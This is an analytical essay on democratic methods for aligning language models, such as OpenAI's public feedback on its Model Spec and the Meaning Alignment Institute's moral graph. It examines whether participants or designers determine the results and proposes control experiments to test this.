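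The 80 per cent figure shows that people tended to prefer the replies the ranker placed higher, but it doesn't establish that they agreed with the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training included data on human preferences and that this probably influenced how it interpreted the text. The ranker could therefore have placed popular replies higher whatever rules the Spec contained. OpenAI could test this by having it rank the same replies without the Spec, or with some of the Spec's rules reversed. If the ranker's agreement with people stayed near 80 per cent, little of it would be due to the Spec.

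OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into edits:

- **Automated.** A reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations, proposed changes to the Spec, and used the ranker to select those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'.
- **Led by a researcher.** A researcher read the responses as a whole and proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address the intent of each change.

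The automated method can handle many more participants, but it missed some subtleties. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method did not. The method also depends on how one model interprets the Spec, so an edit that changes the ranker's behaviour might have no effect on another model. Similarly, the rewritten guidelines in Han and Kim's study increased agreement among the judges but not between the judges and people.

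Some proposals clarified wording that already agreed with what participants wanted, and others would have changed a principle. Internal reviewers at OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. They weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that could not be seen in the data, such as the chance that a more permissive rule would enable mass manipulation. Proposals to change a rule were less likely to succeed the more authority the rule had in the Spec, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all others.

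A company has good reasons to keep this control. Participants judged one conversation at a time. OpenAI gives the example of erotica, which participants judged without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. Similarly, someone who thinks one campaign message is harmless may still object to a model writing a million of them, each aimed at a different voter.

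But OpenAI never showed participants the final edits to check them, and it admits that deciding whether opinions about single conversations support a general change "is not an exact science". Collective Dialogues had the opposite weakness, since its participants voted on the wording of clauses but not on the replies a model would write under them. OpenAI could have shown participants each proposed edit beside the replies a model gave before and after it. OpenAI itself writes that getting at the truth would require asking people directly about a change and its effects on the model.

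The Spec remains a written document rather than a graph. OpenAI describes it as a combination of background values and explicit rules, and says it is investing in public feedback mechanisms, including collective alignment. The Spec also contains worked examples that function much like precedents, although OpenAI writes them itself. In one, a tobacco company asks for a business plan, and the model should write it without raising moral concerns.

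*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* applies this example to a different request. All of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers say contradicts the tobacco example. A defender of the refusal could answer that the essay would have to contain false claims, while a business plan for selling cigarettes would not. The example shows how to handle the tobacco company's request, but a model still has to decide whether the vaccine essay is a similar case.

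## Testing who decided the outcome, participants or designers

The main evidence that the moral graph is legitimate comes from asking participants what they thought of the process. This evidence is hard to interpret because people can be satisfied with a consultation whether or not they decided anything.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, 70.3 per cent said they had learned about other people's values, and 75.2 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also showed participants their own card beside two neighbouring cards from the finished graph, one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise. Of those asked, 89 per cent agreed that their card had ended up in a fair position.

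The paper describes that last result in three ways. The main text says people thought their card's position was fair, the abstract says they thought the whole graph was fair, and an appendix says people whose card had lost endorsed the winning card over their own. The appendix's claim is much stronger, because a candidate can accept that she lost a fair election and still think she was the better candidate. The question described in the main text supports only the claim about position.

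For comparison, the researchers ran two consultations on Polis, the voting website used in Collective Constitutional AI, each with 300 participants representative of the United States. One asked for rules for a chatbot in general and reused starting statements from the earlier exercise. The other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the Christian girl's question about abortion, and its starting statements were 25 early answers people typed to the moral graph interviewer. The moral graph scored higher than Polis on every question the researchers considered relevant.

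The abortion run is the more useful comparison because it gave Polis users the same situation as moral graph participants. Otherwise, people might prefer the moral graph simply because a real situation is more interesting than a request for rules. But the two experiences still differed in many ways. For example, a chatbot asked moral graph participants about their lives and wrote a card about what they cared for, while Polis users voted on strangers' sentences. Participants might also have rated the interview highly if their answers were never used. The researchers had invented one of the two methods and ran both, so an independent team should repeat the comparison.

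Participants judged only the process, not a trained model. The institute admits this in *OpenAI x DFT* and expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike. It also asked participants whether their contributions would help make ChatGPT wiser, and both Republicans and Democrats thought they probably would. Their answers show only that they believed they had influence.

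As a control, the researchers could show half the participants the real graph and the other half a version with the two neighbouring cards swapped, so that the card others had judged less wise appeared as the wiser one. If nearly as many people called the swapped version fair, the original 89 per cent would mostly reflect a willingness to agree, like the one Barari and colleagues found when people confirmed a chatbot's summaries.

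The 11 per cent who did not agree, about 55 people, also matter. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a result acceptable to a majority can still consistently fail a minority. Party probably doesn't explain the dissent, since Republicans endorsed the values they had submitted and voted for even more strongly than Democrats did. The researchers could check whether the dissenters share a faith or an experience by comparing their cards and first answers with everyone else's.

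### Who makes each decision

The table compares the moral graph with the Case Law team's repository and the policies from Collective Dialogues. "Situation" is what people are asked about, "wording" is the text they are shown, and "comparison" is what they weigh and the question they answer. "Aggregation" is how their answers become a result, and "application" is how that result is used to answer a new message. Each entry shows who decides, whether participants can see the decision during the process, and whether they can reject it.

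| Decision | Moral graph | Case repository | Policy clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Designers; seen; only by picking another scenario | Team, experts and GPT-4; seen; small edits only | Team; seen; no |
| Wording | GPT-4; seen; yes, by asking for changes | Team's five templates; seen; only by a low rating | GPT-4, experts and team; seen; yes, by vote |
| Comparison | GPT-4's pairs and stories; seen; yes, by answering "no" | Team's rating questions; seen; no | Team's clause-by-clause vote; seen; no |
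| Aggregation | Designers' majority rule and PageRank; unseen; no | Team's counting rule; unseen; no | Team's support formula; unseen; only the resulting clauses |
| Application | A model; unseen; no | Software and a model; unseen; no | A model; unseen; no |

Participants' power is greatest over wording. Only the policy vote lets them strike out the exact sentence a model would later receive, although that sentence may be too vague to decide much. Moral graph participants can ask for changes to their own card, but the interviewer can ignore the request, as happened to the woman who approved "Religious Adherence" only for fellow Christians. None of the designs gives participants a say in how the wording is applied, because their involvement has ended by then.

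### The argument that the gap narrows

Cards and cases exclude more replies than principles do. When a parent asks what to do about a son who won't do his homework, a developer could satisfy "be helpful" with almost any reply, including a timetable of punishments, a reward chart or a question about what the boy enjoys. The card "Igniting Curiosity" rules out the punishments and the reward chart. A verdict on an actual reply is even more specific. Developers who apply cards or verdicts have fewer replies to choose from, so their own preferences matter less.

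Klingefjord and colleagues consider the alternative of keeping the guidance vague and relying on a model to judge what is wise. They concede that this could work, but nobody would then know which values were guiding the model, or whether those values were the best available, merely average, or skewed by its training data. If the considerations are written down, people can at least dispute them.

An auditor can also trace each winning card to individual people. If "Igniting Curiosity" wins, the records show who described that value in an interview and who judged it wiser than discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a shared value should belong to an identifiable group, so that anyone can check who holds it. A thousand votes for "be respectful" do not identify such a group, because the voters may have meant different things by it.

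The designers also didn't choose which values won. They wrote the interview prompts before anyone had mentioned informed autonomy or curiosity, and the same prompts could have produced a graph in which discipline won. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the process had clarified their thinking, which would be surprising if the prompts had a strong liberal slant.

### The argument that the judgment moves

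Designers can favour some kinds of values over others without knowing which values will win. The interviewer's prompts treat a rule as a means to some further good. The stories present wisdom as one person's change of mind. Using PageRank this way assumes that support for one move carries over to the next. Each of these assumptions is moral or has moral consequences, and participants didn't vote on any of them.

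GPT-4 also determined which moves participants could consider, since they could reject a move it proposed but could not propose one themselves. If no story ends with a particular card, no arrow leads to that card, and PageRank gives it the lowest possible score. It then ranks below every card that has an arrow leading to it, even if most participants would have judged it the wisest.

The order in which people take part may also affect the outcome, because the first person to express a value supplies the card that later participants see. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which summaries written by language models under-represented minority views and changed with the order of the input. This is only indirect evidence, because merging cards differs from summarising. The institute could test for an order effect by shuffling the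 order of participants and merging their cards again.

These problems limit what records can prove. The records trace the "Religious Adherence" card to a woman who called abortion murder. They show that she took part, but not that she determined the card's content.

In its later work, the Meaning Alignment Institute also specified values precisely, apparently without public participation. In 2024 it released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on synthetic conversations. For each user question, a language model followed a series of prompts to reason about the person's situation and identify the relevant attentional policies. The description of the training mentions no interviews or votes, and the model's page reports no evaluation. The institute's *Research Applications*, a list of its projects, also included a large synthetic moral graph for training a model.

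Such a model could follow very specific considerations that no member of the public had chosen. So even if cards exclude more replies than principles do, the public may not have decided which ones.

### Whether a visible choice is better than a hidden one

Defenders of these methods can reply that someone always makes such choices, and that it is better to make them openly. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that explicit methods can be more transparent and easier to contest than the norms hidden in RLHF. It says that aligning a model to "aggregate preference" in practice means aligning it to whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget. The institute likewise says that an outside group could audit the step from interview to card. It thinks a readable graph would make it harder for a company to secretly promote a value that was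 good for its business.

This argument is persuasive as a comparison with RLHF, which keeps no record of a rater's reasons. Anyone can read and object to the prompt that tells the interviewer to look for the good a rule makes possible.

However, a critic could read all of the interviewer's instructions without learning whether different instructions would have changed the winning card. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech*, the interviewer double-checks that it is not "incepting values in people's minds". An auditor can confirm that the prompts call for this check, but would need an experiment to find out whether it works, because the model doing the checking is the one that might have planted the value.

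WiseLLama has a similar limit. The model marks passages in its replies with the situation and consideration that inspired them, which gives users more information than an unexplained answer. But the model writes these labels itself, so a plausible label may not be the real reason for a passage. Even an accurate label would trace the passage to a series of prompts rather than to a participant.

People also need some way to act on what they find. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes how a judge gives reasons for a decision, which later judges can use when they treat it as precedent. The losing side can often appeal. The woman whose condition disappeared from her card had no one to appeal to, and publishing the prompts would not have changed that. Auditability is therefore most useful when it leads to an experiment or an appeal, because otherwise the public can see who made a choice but can't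 do anything about it.

Another reply is that every procedure needs a designer, since somebody has to write the ballot paper and participants cannot vote on every detail of the procedure first. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to designers using any judgment at all. But designers should have to defend a choice if it changes the winner and they could reasonably have made it differently. For example, drawing the boundaries of a voting district can decide an election, while choosing the colour of the ballot paper almost never does.

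Calling a method democratic doesn't help identify those choices. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that crowdsourcing, RLHF and Constitutional AI can all be used whether experts or the public set the norms. It also reports Schuster and Kilov's argument that existing proposals for democratic alignment all rely on undemocratic procedures.

### Which design choices the public could make

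If some design choices decide the outcome, the public could make those choices too. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, look for stages in the development of an AI system at which collective decisions are possible. They begin with whether to build the system for a given use at all, then consider its data, labels, architecture and training objectives, how developers align it, whether it is ready for release, and how it behaves in use.

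The moral graph study gave participants a say mainly in alignment. Its interviewer asked what ChatGPT should consider in its response to the girl, which assumes that ChatGPT should respond. If a participant objected to a chatbot advising her at all, the interviewer would still try to turn the objection into a card about how to advise her.

Bachmann and colleagues write an AI system as f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is the user's message, each P is what one affected person says they want, and Y is the reply. This lets them borrow tests from social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences become a group decision. One such test, anonymity, requires a procedure to treat everyone's preferences alike. A system that ignores everyone passes this test, so passing it does not show that anyone had influence.

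For some of the other tests, they suggest comparing the reply with f(X), the reply the system gives when it ignores the public's input. If people prefer f(X), the consultation has made things worse. For the moral graph, this would mean having GPT-4 answer the girl once with the winning card and once without it. If participants could not tell which reply was which, the consultation would have had little visible effect on her conversation, however fair the process had seemed.

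Many design choices are too technical to put to a vote directly. Few people have an opinion about PageRank's damping factor. But if someone judges mentors wiser than a list of viewpoints, people could say whether that judgment should also count in favour of critical thinking. Bachmann and colleagues make a similar point about model architecture: the public may care about energy use or explainability without knowing the technical details. For numerical thresholds, they suggest taking the median of people's answers.

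Participants could set the majority an arrow needs by each proposing a figure and taking the median, before anyone knew which arrows it would remove. Suppose five participants propose 50, 60, 60, 70 and 95 per cent. The median is 60. If the last person says 100 instead, to block as many arrows as possible, the median stays at 60, while the average rises from 67 to 68.

Under this approach, someone still has to decide who votes on the design and how much each group's vote counts. Bachmann and colleagues say that people should settle those questions democratically too, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts. But then someone has to choose the council and its experts. The public's answers about design may also be as vague as the principles that cases and cards were meant to improve on. For example, "Indirect support should count for something" is compatible with a damping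 factor of 0.3 or 0.85, and those two settings produced different winners in the four-card example. Bachmann and colleagues accept a similar limit for deployed systems, noting that complex collective decisions are usually infeasible while a system is running, so developers have to condense the public's input into more abstract principles.

They do not propose specific procedures or report any trials. A practical first step would be to find out which design choices change the result and put only those to the public. For example, the public would not need to vote on the damping factor if every value from 0.3 to 0.95 gave the same winners.

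Participants would also have to stay involved for longer than the 15 minutes the moral graph took. *Editorial Alignment* (2026), on aligning a language model to an institution's editorial standards, argues that when participation extends to the wider design, the people who produced the data can examine, contest and revise it, instead of being only "a source to be mined". An editorial team is easier to bring back than 500 people recruited online, but even 30 returning participants could have pointed out that a card was missing a condition.

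### Four tests an assessor could run

An assessor could test the interviewer's influence by repeating the consultation with new participants, randomly assigned to one of two interviewer models. The prompts and later steps should stay the same. Each model should run the consultation twice with separate samples, because the results will differ somewhat by chance. Suppose the graph has ten contexts, and two runs with the same interviewer agree on the winning value in eight of them. If runs with different interviewers agree in seven or eight, the participants are probably determining the result. If they agree in only three, the choice of interviewer strongly affects it.

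Matching cards across the runs would require judgment, so people who don't know which interviewer produced a card should do it. One group should also have human interviewers, because two language models trained on similar text may share a bias. A version that needs no new interviews would give the existing transcripts to a second model and ask it to write the cards again. That would test how the cards were written, but not the questions that led to them.

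The 2024 study used GPT-4 for its interviews and does not report repeating them with another model. Wuttke and colleagues had trouble when they moved their interviewer to GPT-5, which suggests that the choice of model matters.

**An assessor could show the stories in reverse.** As in the experiment proposed earlier, some participants would see each original story, others would see its reverse, and a third group would see the two cards without a story. Testing 20 arrows with 100 people for each direction would take 4,000 judgments. At three judgments per person, that is about 1,330 people, plus those who see only the cards. The margin of error for each story would be at most ten percentage points.

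If most people approve the original move and reject the reverse, they are judging the values, which supports the case for narrowing. If most approve both, the story GPT-4 writes can determine which value wins. The group without a story would show how much approval depends on the story.

Klingefjord and colleagues report no such experiment, but there is some indirect evidence that a story could sway participants. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people received advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and it influenced their judgments even when it came without an argument. A story about someone else's life is less direct than advice, but readers can still tell from it which answer the writer favours.

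Without recruiting new participants, an assessor could test how much the ranking formula matters by recomputing the winners with different damping factors, with direct votes instead of PageRank, and with a two-thirds majority required for each arrow. Some contexts will have results so close that any small change could reverse them, so the assessor also needs to measure how often winners change by chance. One way is to draw 500 participants at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, recompute the winners, and repeat this process a thousand times. If changing the formula changes the winners no more often than redrawing the participants does, the designers' choice of formula is not an important influence on the outcome. If it changes them much more often, that choice decided some of the results.

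The same test works for the other designs. The assessor could retrieve 5 or 30 precedents from a case repository instead of 15, or rank policy clauses by average support instead of by support in the least supportive group.

Klingefjord and colleagues have published one partial result, in which the value "Informed Autonomy" rose in the ranking under PageRank but fell slightly under direct votes. The formula therefore affected that value's rank, but one value is too few to show how common this is.

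One test would measure how often people and models agree when they apply the result. Several people and several models would receive the same new requests, each with two plausible replies, and choose the reply that better fits the guidance. Some would work from the winning card, some from a general principle and some from a randomly chosen card. If the two replies are equally popular overall, two judges will agree half the time by chance. Suppose judges agree 60 per cent of the time with the principle and 75 per cent with the winning card. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, that is a rise from 0.2 to 0.5, which would be good evidence that the card leaves less to interpretation than the principle does. The test should include requests on which people disagreed when they had only the principle.

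But models can also agree on a reading that the public would reject, as Han and Kim's work on grading guidelines suggests. The assessor should therefore show the chosen replies to the people whose interviews produced the card and ask whether this is what they meant. If the judges agree and the participants recognise their value in the replies, the result favours narrowing. If the participants don't recognise it, the judges' shared interpretation has determined the outcome instead of what the participants meant.

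Researchers have measured this kind of agreement for constitutions and for OpenAI's specification. The moral graph paper reports no such measurement for values cards. In 2023 the institute planned to generate replies from the cards and check whether participants felt the replies expressed their values as intended.
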